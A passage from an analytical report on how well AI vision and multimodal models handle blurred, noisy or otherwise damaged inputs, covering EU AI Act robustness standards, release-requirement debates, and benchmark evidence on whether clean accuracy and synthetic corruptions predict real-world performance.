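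Publishing a standard faster can also delay corrections to it. CEN and CENELEC have adopted an accelerated procedure that lets them skip the final vote if the response to the draft is positive. They then defer comments to the next version. If they use this procedure for a robustness standard, experts who find a badly specified test may have to wait for the second edition to see it corrected.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) doubts that a general standard of this kind would be specific enough. It argues that robustness isn't a fixed property of a system, so a test has to specify which aspect of performance should stay stable, which disturbances the system must withstand and where it will operate. The planned standards cover all sectors alike and don't yet give providers a range of technical options suited to a system's purpose, although the Commission recognised the need for such a range in its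 request.

If the standard is late and the dates don't move again, Article 15 will apply without it. Each provider will then have to choose and defend its own tests and thresholds, with no presumption that it complies. The amendment cites the delay in standards as one reason compliance had become a heavier burden than lawmakers expected.

### What developers require of themselves

Leading AI developers make release depend on tests of things other than robustness. In its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI committed to having safeguards in place before releasing a model with high capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. These conditions do not cover ordinary accuracy on poor inputs, so a model that misread every dim photograph could meet them all, though OpenAI might delay it for commercial reasons.

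The 2026 system cards from OpenAI and Anthropic have a similar emphasis. A deployer therefore can't treat a model's release as evidence that it works well with damaged images.

### A survey on auditing

People who work on robustness broadly support testing for it. Owotogbe and colleagues reviewed 74 studies, derived 43 requirements for an audit of AI robustness, and asked 128 practitioners to rate each one. Of the practitioners, 104 (81 percent) agreed that an audit should include stress tests of the model, 16 were neutral and 8 disagreed.

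That figure is less impressive next to those for the other requirements. Between 72 and 88 percent of respondents agreed with each of the 43 on the list, and 17 had more support than stress testing. The respondents, who gave up nothing by agreeing, seem to have approved of almost everything.

The sample is also weak. Owotogbe and colleagues invited 1,720 people, found largely through searches for terms such as "AI robustness", and 143 replied, so people interested in the subject were probably overrepresented. Of the 128 whose answers counted, 57 percent were aged 18 to 24, and 40 percent had less than a year's experience of assessing or auditing robustness.

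The survey covered what an audit should include, and a person can want an audit to include stress tests without wanting a bad result to block release. The item closest to a release requirement was about building robustness checks into the process by which developers release and update models, and 84 percent agreed with it. Owotogbe and colleagues explain that stopping a release is one possible response to a failed check, but the item covered only the checks.

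In their detailed answers, respondents favoured tests that depend on how a system is used. About 86 percent agreed that an audit should adapt its tests to the field in which the system operates. Common metrics had 83 percent support, but 11 percent disagreed, the most for any item. In the written comments, one respondent warned against "over-burdening low risk systems", and another proposed stricter requirements for riskier ones.

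### The case against a general requirement

#### No single set of conditions

A general-purpose model isn't built for a particular camera, microphone or user. One company may use it to sort scanned invoices and another to interpret video from a building site. A list of conditions that covered both uses would include many that are irrelevant to one or the other, so poor performance with frost on the lens would count against a model used only on scans. *Lost in Vagueness* objects to treating robustness as a fixed property, and the objection applies here because the developers of these models don't know where people will use them.

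Supporters of a general floor could limit it to blur, noise and compression, which are common almost everywhere. They would still have to choose a severity for each, and blur that is normal in photographs taken by blind people may be very rare in images from a document scanner.

#### Thresholds

Any threshold is partly arbitrary, and when models perform similarly, the regulator's choice of threshold can matter far more than the quality of any model. In the MMBench results of Saxena and colleagues, all nine models in the main comparison have between 53 and 62 percent accuracy on strongly upsampled images. A minimum of 65 percent would block all nine, while a minimum of 50 percent would allow them all. Failing a model on this test would also be misleading, because a deployer can avoid the problem by not enlarging its images.

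A regulator could base the threshold on something outside the test, such as the accuracy of the people who now do the job. It could also compare how much the same damage affects people and models. In SCEval, models lost five times as many points as human annotators under the worst visual corruption. These reference points are better than a round number, but they exist only for a particular task, so they don't help to set a minimum for a general model.

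#### Training to the test

A developer that knows which kinds of damage a test uses can train its model on them. For example, the augmented planner of Fu and colleagues would do well on a test of blur and dimming, the damage in its training data, but would remain about as sensitive to compression as before.

If a release rule tests models on a list of types of damage, developers may train their models on those types. How much of a problem this is depends on how well the list matches the damage a model will encounter in use. If a product's inputs will only be blurred or dimmed, the rule should encourage training on blur and dimming. No list covers most of the damage a general model will encounter, so good results on the list are weaker evidence of how well it will perform in use.

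Keeping the test secret, or changing it every year, would make it harder to train for but also less predictable. A company could spend months preparing a product and fail because of a condition it had no reason to expect, which is difficult to defend when the company could also be fined.

#### The cost of waiting

Blocking a model's release leaves people with whatever they had before. In the small example, the robustness floor keeps O in use and A off the market, even though A's overall accuracy is 4.8 percentage points higher than O's if 30 percent of the pictures are blurred. For a service that handles 10,000 photographs a day, a 60-day delay would then mean about 28,800 more wrong answers.

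This objection affects some forms of requirement more than others. A passes the no-loss rule, because the rule compares it with the model that people would otherwise use. The objection is also weaker when the new system would replace a careful person and work without supervision, because waiting may then cost money but prevent errors.

Some critics, including the legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo, argue that the EU's AI Act already demands too much of high-risk systems. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) describes the amendment's changes as "more cosmetic than real" and says they mainly delay the problem. If that is right, providers will face the same problem in December 2027, unless the standards have made the demands more specific by then.

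### Requirements for products and disclosure for models

An intermediate position divides the duties. The developer of a general model would have to test it on common kinds of damage and publish the results, but no result would block release. The company that builds a product for a particular use would have to meet a minimum standard of robustness under the conditions of that use. It would test the complete product, including any quality check, restoration software and human review.

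The difference between testing a model and testing a product can be large. Take a form-reading service that uses model A and must get at least 75 percent right in every condition. A alone scores 60 on blurred photographs and fails. Now add the quality check described earlier, which detects four in five blurred photographs and asks the customer for another. If every replacement is sharp, the service's accuracy on requests that began with a blurred photograph is

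$$0.8 \times 90 + 0.2 \times 60 = 84$$

and it passes. If only half of the replacements are sharp, 60 percent of these requests still end with a blurred photograph:

$$0.4 \times 90 + 0.6 \times 60 = 72$$

The service then fails because of differences in what its customers can do, even though the model and software are the same. The company could not have distinguished these cases by testing the model. It would have to try the service on real customers, including those with unsteady hands or poor sight, before a full release.

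*Lost in Vagueness* proposes layered standards that would suit this arrangement, with details that depend on the use case, the data and the model. A common layer might define what a robustness test must report, while a medical imaging layer might list scanner faults and a speech recognition layer might list the noises found in a clinic. Owotogbe and colleagues conclude that a robust model doesn't guarantee a robust system, because failures can start in preprocessing, in other software or in how people use the system.

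The AI Act already has roughly this structure. Article 15 applies to high-risk systems, and developers of general models have to give information to the companies that build on those models. But the Act does not explicitly require those developers to report accuracy on damaged inputs.

#### Objections from supporters of a stricter rule

People who want a requirement for the model itself object that this puts the duty on companies that often can't fix the problem. A company that rents a commercial model can't retrain it. It can add a quality check or choose another model, but neither helps much when every available model fails on damage that the company can't avoid. The developer could have trained the model on that damage once for all its customers.

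Companies would also repeat each other's tests. If 100 companies build on the same model, each may pay to discover that it handles grainy pictures badly. With compulsory disclosure, a company could start from the published profile and test only what is specific to its product.

Another difficulty is that the product depends on a model its maker doesn't control. Developers update models, and a new version can lose more accuracy under noise than its predecessor, as the later of the two Gemini Flash versions in SCEval did. Two respondents in the auditing survey raised the general problem of outside components. To address it, Owotogbe and colleagues added a requirement that audits identify the external models a system depends on and state how limited access to them restricts the audit's conclusions. A release rule could similarly require a fixed model version, or a new test whenever the version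 changes.

#### Objections from opponents of any requirement

Opponents reply that setting the threshold for products instead of models doesn't make it less arbitrary. Somebody still has to decide that a form reader must score 75 percent on blurred photographs rather than 70, and would have to make that kind of decision for hundreds of uses. The requirement would also apply more often to small companies, which have less money for testing than large model developers. Opponents would rather let customers set the minimum in their contracts.

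Contracts can work well when the customer suffers the consequences of errors. A company that buys a system to read its own invoices will soon notice if it reads them badly. But contracts do little for people who don't sign them, such as pedestrians and patients. This suggests requiring minimum results only for products whose errors can seriously harm people outside the contract, and letting buyers of products like the invoice reader set their own terms. That is close to the aim of the high-risk category.

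Opponents also suspect that once every developer has to publish accuracy under blur, large customers and insurers may start to demand a minimum score, and developers will train on whichever conditions must be reported. Supporters can accept the first effect, since the purpose of disclosure is to inform customers. The second is a reason to revise the list of conditions regularly, which is easier when a poor result brings no legal penalty.

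#### General assistants

The division of duties works least well when there is no separate product maker. For example, someone with low vision may photograph a medicine label and ask a general assistant for the dose. The assistant's developer supplies both the model and the app, and didn't build the app for reading medicine labels. If only specialised products have to meet a minimum level of robustness, the requirement won't cover this use, although a mistake could be as serious as one by a medical device.

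A rule could treat such an app as a product for the uses its developer advertises. A company that promotes its assistant to blind people as a way to read labels would then have to test it on the sort of blurred and badly framed pictures that Garg and colleagues studied. The minimum would not cover uses that the developer can foresee but doesn't advertise. For those, users would have only the published results and any warning the app gives.

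## Whether clean accuracy predicts the ranking on damaged inputs

Someone choosing an assistant to read medicine labels could take the one with the best published scores on clean inputs, and so could a hospital or a carmaker. A buyer loses little by doing this if damaged inputs rarely change how the models rank. If the ranking changes a lot, the buyer needs to look at results for the conditions in which it will use the model.

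### Counting rank reversals

One way to compare two rankings is to take every pair of models and check whether the same model is ahead in both. Kendall's rank correlation summarises the result. With $C$ for the number of pairs that keep their order and $D$ for the number that reverse, it is

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{C + D}$$

Kendall's $\tau$ equals 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if half the pairs reverse, and −1 if one ranking is the reverse of the other. Eleven models make 55 pairs. If 17 of them reverse and 38 don't, $\tau = (38 - 17)/55 \approx 0.38$.

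Even with a correlation of only 0.38, the ranking on clean inputs gives the right order for 69 percent of the pairs of models. Kendall's measure also counts all reversals equally, whether a model loses a lead of a tenth of a point or ten points.

A model that leads another by $g$ points on clean inputs falls behind on damaged inputs only if its drop in accuracy exceeds the other's by more than $g$ points. So the ranking stays the same when drops vary little from model to model, even if all of them are large.

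### Driving models

Fu and colleagues provide the most direct evidence against using the ranking on clean inputs to predict the ranking on damaged ones. They ranked 11 driving models on clean images and under nine corruptions, using 12,146 test scenes from 136 recorded drives. Ten of the models come from earlier work, and the eleventh, DriveBase, is their own. Every model planned one path per scene, and each corruption had one fixed strength.

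| Corruption | Kendall's correlation with the clean ranking | Pairs reversed, of 55 | Smallest and largest drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.85 | 4 | 0.0 and 2.5 |
| Overexposure | 0.85 | 4 | 0.1 and 3.5 |
| Dimming | 0.82 | 5 | 0.3 and 9.1 |
| Motion blur | 0.82 | 5 | 0.4 and 4.3 |
| Blur | 0.78 | 6 | 1.4 and 5.3 |
| JPEG compression | 0.71 | 8 | 0.2 and 6.6 |
| Fog | 0.64 | 10 | 1.5 and 30.3 |
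| Rain | 0.60 | 11 | −0.3 and 9.7 |
| Snow | 0.38 | 17 | 1.8 and 32.6 |

AutoVLA ranks sixth on clean images but last in both fog and snow. In snow it scores 56.9, about 16 points below a version of the NoRD model that it beat by 13 points on clean images. OneVL rises from seventh on clean images to second in snow because it loses only 2.8 points.

The 17 reversals under snow reflect only a few differences between models. Nine involve AutoVLA or WAM-Flow, the two models that snow harms most. Each of the other eight is between one of three planners built on a model called ReCogDrive, which lose 5 to 6 points in snow, and either OneVL or one of two versions of Qwen-Drive, which lose 2 to 3. One difference between designs is therefore counted eight times. Without AutoVLA and WAM-Flow, the correlation under snow would be 0.56.

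DriveBase, which ranks first on clean images, also does well on damaged ones. It is first under five of the nine corruptions and never lower than third, and it has the best average over the nine in 77 percent of random resamplings of the drives. This is partly because Fu and colleagues trained it on blurred and dimmed images. But ReCogDrive-8B, which ranks second on clean images, would also be a good choice. Among the ten models from earlier work, it is first under six of the nine corruptions, and its worst result is fourth place, in snow.

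Changing the clean score alters the ranking even more than snow does. Fu and colleagues also scored the undamaged scenes with a newer version of NAVSIM's measure, which adds terms such as how consistent a car's successive plans are. OneVL ranks first on that measure, AutoVLA second and DriveBase ninth. The two clean rankings disagree on 36 of the 55 pairs of models, more than twice as many as snow reverses. A carmaker that wants to follow the clean ranking must therefore first choose which clean measure to use.

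### Models that combine pictures, sound and text

The results of Kang and colleagues support clean accuracy as a predictor much more strongly. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads on clean inputs and under all 14 kinds of heavy damage, although its lead under visual noise is only 0.6 points, or less than two questions. Gemini 3 Pro is second on clean inputs and under every kind of damage except hidden regions, where it is third.

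The main table compares 14 models, or 91 pairs, under 14 kinds of damage, which gives 1,274 comparisons. The model with the lower clean accuracy does better on damaged inputs in only 60 of these, just under 5 percent. Noise causes 11 of these reversals and typing errors cause 7. No other kind of damage causes more than 5, and low resolution causes only 1. Even under noise, Kendall's correlation with the clean ranking is 0.76.

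Most of these reversals are between models with similar accuracy on clean inputs. In 56 of the 60, the clean lead was less than 3 points, or about eight questions. Gemini 2.5 Flash, MiniCPM-o 4.5 and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which are within 1.8 points of one another on clean inputs, account for 24 of the reversals. With 273 questions, chance could produce many of these reversals.

The remaining four reversals all occur under noise, and three of them involve Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus. It rises from eighth place to third, while Gemini 3.5 Flash falls from fifth to eighth. The largest lead lost is Gemini 3 Flash's 7.3 points over Qwen. People who favor testing models under the conditions of use have this sort of case in mind, but it is rare in this table.

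The ranking holds because the better models, as a group, lose about as much accuracy as the others. Under heavy noise, the six Gemini models lose 11.6 points on average and the other eight models lose 11.3, so the Gemini models, which start higher, mostly stay higher.

When Kang and colleagues damage two or three inputs at once and average the results for each combination, only 1 of 364 pairs reverses its clean-accuracy order. This figure deserves less weight because averaging can hide reversals. For example, Gemini 3.5 Flash leads Qwen by 5 points on average when text and picture are both damaged, but those tests include heavy noise, which on its own puts Flash 7.6 points behind.

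### Photographs, documents and charts

The figures that Saxena and colleagues report are also enough to calculate each model's average accuracy on damaged images. This equals the model's clean accuracy minus its average drop, which is its mean relative corruption error multiplied by the accuracy points that the image adds.

On MMBench, the top two of the nine models in the main comparison, Qwen3-VL-30B and Qwen3-VL-8B, keep their places when inputs are damaged. InternVL3.5-8B falls from third to sixth, but its lead on clean inputs over the three models that overtake it was at most 0.7 points. On MMMU-Pro, InternVL3.5-14B stays first, while Gemma falls from sixth to last, behind models it had led by up to 1.8 points on clean inputs.

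Strong upsampling, the most harmful corruption on MMBench, reverses the order of 8 of the 35 model pairs that were not tied on clean images. Qwen3-VL-30B loses the largest lead, which was 2.3 points over Qwen3-VL-4B on clean images.

Charts and tables are the clearest exception. For each of 18 systems, Cheng and colleagues report clean accuracy and the share of it that remains in the system's worst setting. Multiplying the two gives the accuracy in that setting:

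| Charts, tables and geometry diagrams | Clean accuracy | Worst accuracy | Clean rank | Worst-case rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 78.2 | 48.8 | 1 | 4 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking | 77.0 | 44.6 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.8 | 51.5 | 3 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.5 | 61.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, thinking | 69.7 | 60.6 | 5 | 2 |

Of the 152 untied pairs of systems, 21 reverse order on damaged inputs. In nine of these, the clean lead was more than 3 points, and the largest lead to reverse was 8.5 points. On documents, receipts and handwriting, only 8 pairs of the same systems reverse, and Gemini 3 Flash ranks first both on clean images and in the worst setting.

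The contrast between the tasks is more reliable than the number of reversals. Cheng and colleagues chose corruptions partly because they separated the models, and taking each model's worst result gives extra weight to unlucky scores. Both choices could inflate the number of reversals, but they also apply to the document task, where the ranking mostly stayed the same.

### Why two measures give different answers

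Some of the disagreement comes from arithmetic. A model's error rate on damaged inputs is its clean error rate plus its drop:

$$E_{c,s} = (1 - \mathrm{Acc}_{\text{clean}}) + \Delta_{c,s}$$

Every term in mean corruption error includes the clean error rate. On MMBench, Qwen3-VL-30B gets 9.3 percent of questions wrong when the images are clean, and its error rate rises by an average of 1.7 points when they are damaged. For Gemma, the figures are 14.7 percent and 2.8 points. Their error rates on damaged images therefore differ by about 6.5 points, and 5.4 points of that gap already exist on clean images.

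Across the nine models, clean error rates differ by up to 5.4 points, while average drops in accuracy differ by less than 2. Mean corruption error therefore ranks the models in roughly the same order as clean error. The measure is valid for a buyer, who cares about all the errors, but it isn't independent evidence that accurate models resist damage better.

The drop, which is clean accuracy minus damaged accuracy, is not tied to the clean ranking in this way. If anything, higher clean accuracy tends to make the drop larger. A model that does well on the clean test by luck will seem to lose more accuracy under every corruption, unless the same luck also raises its scores on the damaged versions.

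The share of clean accuracy that a model keeps has a similar problem, because a model can keep a larger share and still get fewer questions right. Cheng and colleagues conclude that greater capability doesn't guarantee greater robustness, citing InternVL3.5 among their examples. In its worst setting on documents, the 14-billion-parameter version keeps 84 percent of its clean accuracy and the 38-billion version keeps 79 percent. But the larger model gets more questions right there, 49.9 percent against 46.8. On charts, the smaller model is ahead by about a percentage point. The model with the best clean score can therefore usually be the best on damaged inputs, even if clean accuracy doesn't predict robustness measured as the share kept.

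### When a clean lead is safe

The size of the lead is the best guide. This table counts reversals in three of the studies, separated by the lead on clean inputs:

| Comparison | Lead under 3 points | Lead over 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pictures, sound and text, 14 kinds of damage | 56 of 266 (21%) | 4 of 1,008 (0.4%) |
| Driving, nine corruptions | 55 of 279 (20%) | 15 of 216 (7%) |
| Documents, worst setting | 7 of 25 (28%) | 1 of 127 (1%) |
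| Charts and tables, worst setting | 12 of 27 (44%) | 9 of 125 (7%) |

The three-point dividing line was chosen for convenience, and a point of driving score isn't equivalent to a point of accuracy, but the pattern is similar throughout. A buyer can usually rely on the clean order when models are far apart, but often can't when choosing among the leaders, which is the more common situation. For example, the five best earlier driving models are within 0.83 points of each other on clean images.

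A model can lose even a large lead on damaged inputs if it has a weakness that the clean test doesn't reveal. All 15 of the large driving leads that disappeared belonged to AutoVLA or WAM-Flow. The rankings don't show why. AutoVLA reads 12 images from three cameras, and the test damages all of them, while several of its rivals read only one.

Whether the clean ranking holds also depends on the type of damage. Low resolution affects the models in Kang and colleagues' study about equally, so their order stays the same. Heavy visual noise affects them unequally, and fog and snow do the same to the models in the driving tests. A deployer whose cameras work indoors in good light therefore has much less reason to run its own comparison than one whose cameras work outdoors through the winter.

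The type of task also matters. The two Qwen models that lead on clean charts reason at length before answering, and damage lowers their accuracy far more on charts than on documents. A lead on clean inputs may be fragile if it depends on long reasoning about small visual details, although the evidence is only two related models on one benchmark.

A buyer who follows the clean ranking may lose little accuracy even where reversals are common. In snow, DriveBase scores 2.7 points less than the best of the 11 models, and under the other eight corruptions it is at most 1.1 points behind. No model beats the clean leader in any of the single-damage tests by Kang and colleagues, or in the worst setting on documents, but on charts the clean leader trails the best model by 12.7 points. Choosing the model with the highest clean accuracy is therefore a reasonable default for a buyer who can afford it,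 but it can fail badly, and the buyer can't tell from the clean score when it will.

### A study that would settle it

A fair test has to separate the effect of damage from chance. Researchers could rank the models on two sets of clean questions of the same kind. Some pairs of models would swap order between the two sets by chance, and only reversals beyond that number would be evidence that damage changes the ranking. The damaged inputs should be made from the second set, so that a model's luck on the first set's questions doesn't also affect its damaged score.

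The models should be current leaders that a buyer would seriously compare, rather than a range from weak to strong. They should also come from separate developers. The 11 driving models belong to about six families, and ten of the 14 models Kang and colleagues tested are versions of Gemini or Qwen.

The study would need several tasks, including charts and outdoor scenes, and enough questions to measure a lead of one point. For each kind of damage, it should report the rank correlation and how many points a buyer loses by choosing the model with the highest clean accuracy. If that loss stayed below one point almost everywhere, most buyers could choose by clean accuracy alone. If it often reached the 12.7 points seen on charts, they would need to see the robustness profile before choosing.

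## Whether artificial damage predicts failures in real use

A robustness profile helps a buyer only if the test images are damaged in ways similar to the images the model will receive in use. Almost all the profiles described so far are based on clean images that a program has blurred, darkened or compressed. The model that works best on these artificially blurred images may not be the one that works best on customers' blurred photographs.

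### Why researchers damage images artificially

Testers can attribute a loss of accuracy to artificial damage because they can compare the damaged image with its clean original. Real bad photographs seldom have a clean version. Garg and colleagues compared 729 good product photographs by blind and low-vision people with 1,130 faulty ones. GPT-4.1 identified 98.5 percent of the products in the good photographs and 74.9 percent in the faulty ones. But the two sets show different products, so part of the gap could arise because some products are harder to recognise. The researchers found that rounded labels and large panels of text made little difference to GPT-4.1's accuracy, but they couldn't check every way the products differed.

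Programs also make damage repeatable. Another laboratory can add the same fog to the same pictures, or test next year's model on them, without waiting for real fog. This is especially useful for conditions that are rare and dangerous.

### Faults that come together

Most benchmarks apply one kind of damage at a time, whereas 59 percent of the faulty photographs in the study by Garg and colleagues had several faults. These are the shares of products that each model identified, in percent:

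| Photographs | Number | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 729 | 98.5 | 95.7 | 86.1 | 86.8 |
| One fault | 460 | 82.8 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 48.3 |
| Several faults | 670 | 69.4 | 66.9 | 36.1 | 27.8 |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3 | 79.0 | 49.7 | 51.7 |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1 | 87.3 | 70.9 | 34.5 |

GPT-4.1 lost 20.2 points on photographs that were only blurred, 14.9 on those that were only badly framed, and 27.4 on those with both faults. A test that applies one fault at a time would miss the combined loss, and adding the two separate losses would overstate it.

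The choice of faults to test also matters, and ImageNet-C includes neither rotation nor bad framing. Llama identified 44.1 percent of the products in the faulty photographs and Molmo 36.1 percent. The two are almost level on good photographs and on blurred ones, but Molmo is far behind on rotated ones. A buyer who tested only blur would have wrongly expected them to serve blind users about equally well.

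### An old dispute about image classifiers

In 2020, before today's multimodal models existed, researchers argued about whether artificial damage predicts failures in real use. Taori and colleagues measured their classifiers' effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond what clean accuracy predicts, on artificial corruptions and on ImageNetV2. The correlation between the two was only 0.24, and the team concluded that an average over many artificial corruptions doesn't predict robustness to natural changes. But ImageNetV2 contains new photographs, not damaged ones, so this result can't show whether artificial blur predicts real blur.

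*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) tested models on photographs from Flickr with real blur, 1,000 of them according to *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021). All the methods that helped on the artificially damaged images in ImageNet-C, including larger models and more varied training images, also helped on these photographs. This is good evidence that artificial tests can identify useful training methods for blur. However, it covers only one kind of damage, and even when a method helps on both tests, the two tests may rank finished models differently.

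To explain the conflict, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) suggested in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that results carry over from artificial to real damage when a neural network represents the two similarly, and probably don't otherwise. They tested this idea on pairs of artificial alterations, but not on real photographs.

To measure likeness, they recorded how an alteration shifts a network's internal description of an image, averaged over many images. Call this shift $f$. The distance between a training method and a test corruption is the distance from the corruption's average shift to the closest alteration $a$ in a large sample $A$ of those used in training:

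$$d = \min_{a \in A} \left\lVert f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)] \right\rVert$$

Here $c$ ranges over random instances of the corruption. Across 512 training schemes for small photographs, a shorter distance generally went with fewer errors, and the rank correlation was above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

Mintun and colleagues then built ten new corruptions that were unlike those in ImageNet-C, and set their strength so that an ordinary network made about as many errors on both sets. These are the error rates, in percent, for networks with different training:

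| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

AugMix, which blends several common image alterations, and Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to square patches, improve results on ImageNet-C by almost the same amount, 8.9 and 8.8 points. On a new set of corruptions, the improvement falls to 5.3 points for AugMix and 1.1 for Patch Gaussian. Five models that didn't rely mainly on altered training images were not consistently worse on the new set, so the drops aren't simply because it is harder.

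A developer can benefit from this likeness without intending to train for the test. In one experiment, a network trained on a mixture of noisy and motion-blurred images continued to do well on noise until almost none of its training images were noisy. Removing the exact test corruptions from the training data doesn't solve the problem, because other changes to an image can have similar effects. Overlaying shifted copies of a picture, for example, produces something very like blur. Mintun and colleagues recommend a separate set of dissimilar corruptions for the final test. A regulator could use such a set to discourage training to the test.

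### Training and testing with the same program

Some recent work still has this weakness. In *RemoteShield*, Min, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a model for satellite images on simulated cloud and fog and on reworded questions, then tested it with damage from the same program at the same strength. The damage lowered its accuracy on questions about the images from 89.5 percent to 86.7, while the accuracy of EarthDial, the best model on clean inputs, fell from 92.8 percent to 80.0. The training clearly worked against the simulated clouds, but a buyer would want to see results on real ones before paying for the improvement.

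In *On the Robustness of Medical Vision-Language Models*, Imam, Marew and Yaqub (2026) built MediMeta-C, a benchmark that applies artificial damage to several medical image collections. They tested five medical models on five types of imaging and found that performance dropped severely. Adapting a model with a few examples made it more robust. These results give hospitals a reason to test such models, but each hospital would still have to check whether its own scanners produce the faults in the benchmark.

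### Real snow, fog and darkness

In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) compared artificial and real damage directly. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on, all trained on the same collection of ordinary street pictures. They scored the models on artificially damaged versions of such pictures, at the middle severity, and on real pictures taken in fog, rain and snow and at night.

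| Artificial damage | Real condition | Correlation between models' scores |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All four conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A corruption's name is a poor guide to which real conditions it predicts. Artificial frost, which overlays a picture of frost on the scene, predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did. The brightness corruption predicted performance at night only weakly, which is less surprising because it makes pictures lighter. A model's lowest score on any of the 15 corruptions predicted its score in real conditions slightly better than its average score did, which gives some support to reporting the worst condition.

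Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable stand-in for comparing models overall. The correlation of 0.759 is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because a generally better model tends to score higher on every test. Let $r_{af}$ be the correlation between artificial and real scores, and $r_{ac}$ and $r_{fc}$ the correlations of each with clean accuracy. The correlation that remains after allowing for clean accuracy is

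$$\frac{r_{af} - r_{ac}\,r_{fc}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{ac}^2)(1-r_{fc}^2)}}$$

If both kinds of score had a correlation of 0.7 with clean accuracy, controlling for clean accuracy would reduce the correlation between them from 0.759 to 0.53. If both had a correlation of 0.87 with clean accuracy, almost nothing would remain, and a buyer could have learned as much from the clean scores. Agnihotri and colleagues correlated the raw scores, so we can't tell from their headline figure which case applies. The differences between snow and fog are more informative, since general ability should help in both.

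### Damage staged in front of the camera

A compromise is to physically alter the scene or disturb the camera, while keeping a clean picture for comparison. In *R-Bench*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) covered 33 kinds of damage across seven steps from the scene to the model. For the eight kinds in the first two steps, they took a good picture with a robot-mounted camera, then took it again with, for instance, dimmer light, a partly blocked lens or a shaking camera. They used programs to produce the other 25 kinds, such as circuit noise, compression and lost blocks of data.

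Most of the 20 models scored lower on the first two steps, which were staged, than on the other five, which used programmed damage. Li and colleagues suggest that developers had trained the models on programmed damage but not on pictures like the staged ones. But the staged pictures may simply have been harder, since people also scored lower on them. GPT-4o averaged 63.6 out of 100 on the programmed steps and 57.5 on the staged ones, while people's average dropped slightly more, from 69.0 to 61.4.

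GPT-4o seems to have a weakness of its own on five of the staged faults (harsh light, darkness, obstacles in the scene, obstacles on the lens, and camera shake). It scored 53.3 on these and people scored 62.9, the widest gap for any group of damage. Smaller gaps are weak evidence, because the human scores come from only five people and Li and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest.

The rankings are more relevant to a buyer. Li and colleagues calculated how similar the rankings of the 20 models were under different kinds of damage. The rankings under camera damage, and under the five staged faults as a group, agreed least with the others. This suggests that a profile based only on software-generated damage misses some differences between models in real use.

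Later work, including the study of Robust-U1, the model that restores pictures before answering, has used R-Bench to test how models handle real-world damage. Programs produce about three quarters of the kinds of damage in R-Bench, so a higher score could come mostly from better handling of artificial damage.

### Photographed documents

Documents offer a better comparison, because researchers can print a page and photograph it while keeping the correct transcription. In *DocPTBench*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated the effects of photography on 981 digital pages and also photographed 100 of those pages, each under four difficult conditions. General multimodal models lost 18 percent on average and specialised document readers lost 25 percent. The main results pool the simulated and real photographs, so readers cannot use them to check whether simulated damage predicts failures on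 real photographs.

Cui, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Real5-OmniDocBench*, used only physical damage. They printed 1,355 pages from a newer version of the same collection and captured each page in five conditions. One was scanning. For the other four, they used phones to photograph pages that were bent, badly lit, tilted or displayed on a screen. Three document readers appear in both studies:

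| Model | Digital pages: errors | Mostly simulated photographs: errors | Real scans: score | Real phone photographs: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaddleOCR-VL | 10.5 | 37.5 | 92.1 | 83.9 |
| MinerU2.5 | 11.1 | 37.3 | 90.1 | 84.5 |
| dots.ocr | 12.5 | 33.7 | 86.9 | 86.3 |

The errors are for English pages, and 0 is perfect. The scores are out of 100, and the last column averages the four phone conditions.

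In both studies, dots.ocr is last of the three models on the easy pages and first on the photographs. Choosing by the mostly simulated test would therefore have given the best model for real photographs, unlike choosing by the clean test. But the simulated test was a poor guide to the size of the loss. All three models made roughly three times as many errors on the simulated set, while dots.ocr lost only 0.6 points between real scans and real photographs. Some of this difference comes from the scoring, and some may come from Cui and colleagues retaking illegible photographs. Three models are also too few to establish a rule, and the pattern is weaker on Chinese pages, where dots.ocr is second on the easy pages rather than last.

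Some real faults affect models very differently. DeepSeek-OCR 2 and Gemini 3 Pro score 89.6 and 89.5 on scans, but on tilted pages DeepSeek falls to 61.3 while Gemini stays at 89.5. *CC-OCR V2* (2026) also reports that, among 17 models, those with similar overall accuracy often fail under different real conditions. Changes of perspective did relatively little harm in VLM-RobustBench. However, that benchmark uses multiple-choice questions instead of requiring models to transcribe whole pages, so its results could easily mislead a buyer of document software.

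Baidu created Real5-OmniDocBench, and its own model, PaddleOCR-VL-1.6, scores highest on it. Buyers should therefore be more cautious about that result than about the differences among other companies' models.

### When damage raises the score

Artificial damage sometimes seems to improve a model's performance, which Xing and colleagues call the visual-quality paradox. On MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning about pictures, LLaVA-1.6 scored 26.5 percent with clean images and 30.7 percent with simulated fog. The researchers found that LLaVA-1.5 concentrated its attention on fewer parts of an image when the image was damaged, and suggest this might help it ignore irrelevant detail.

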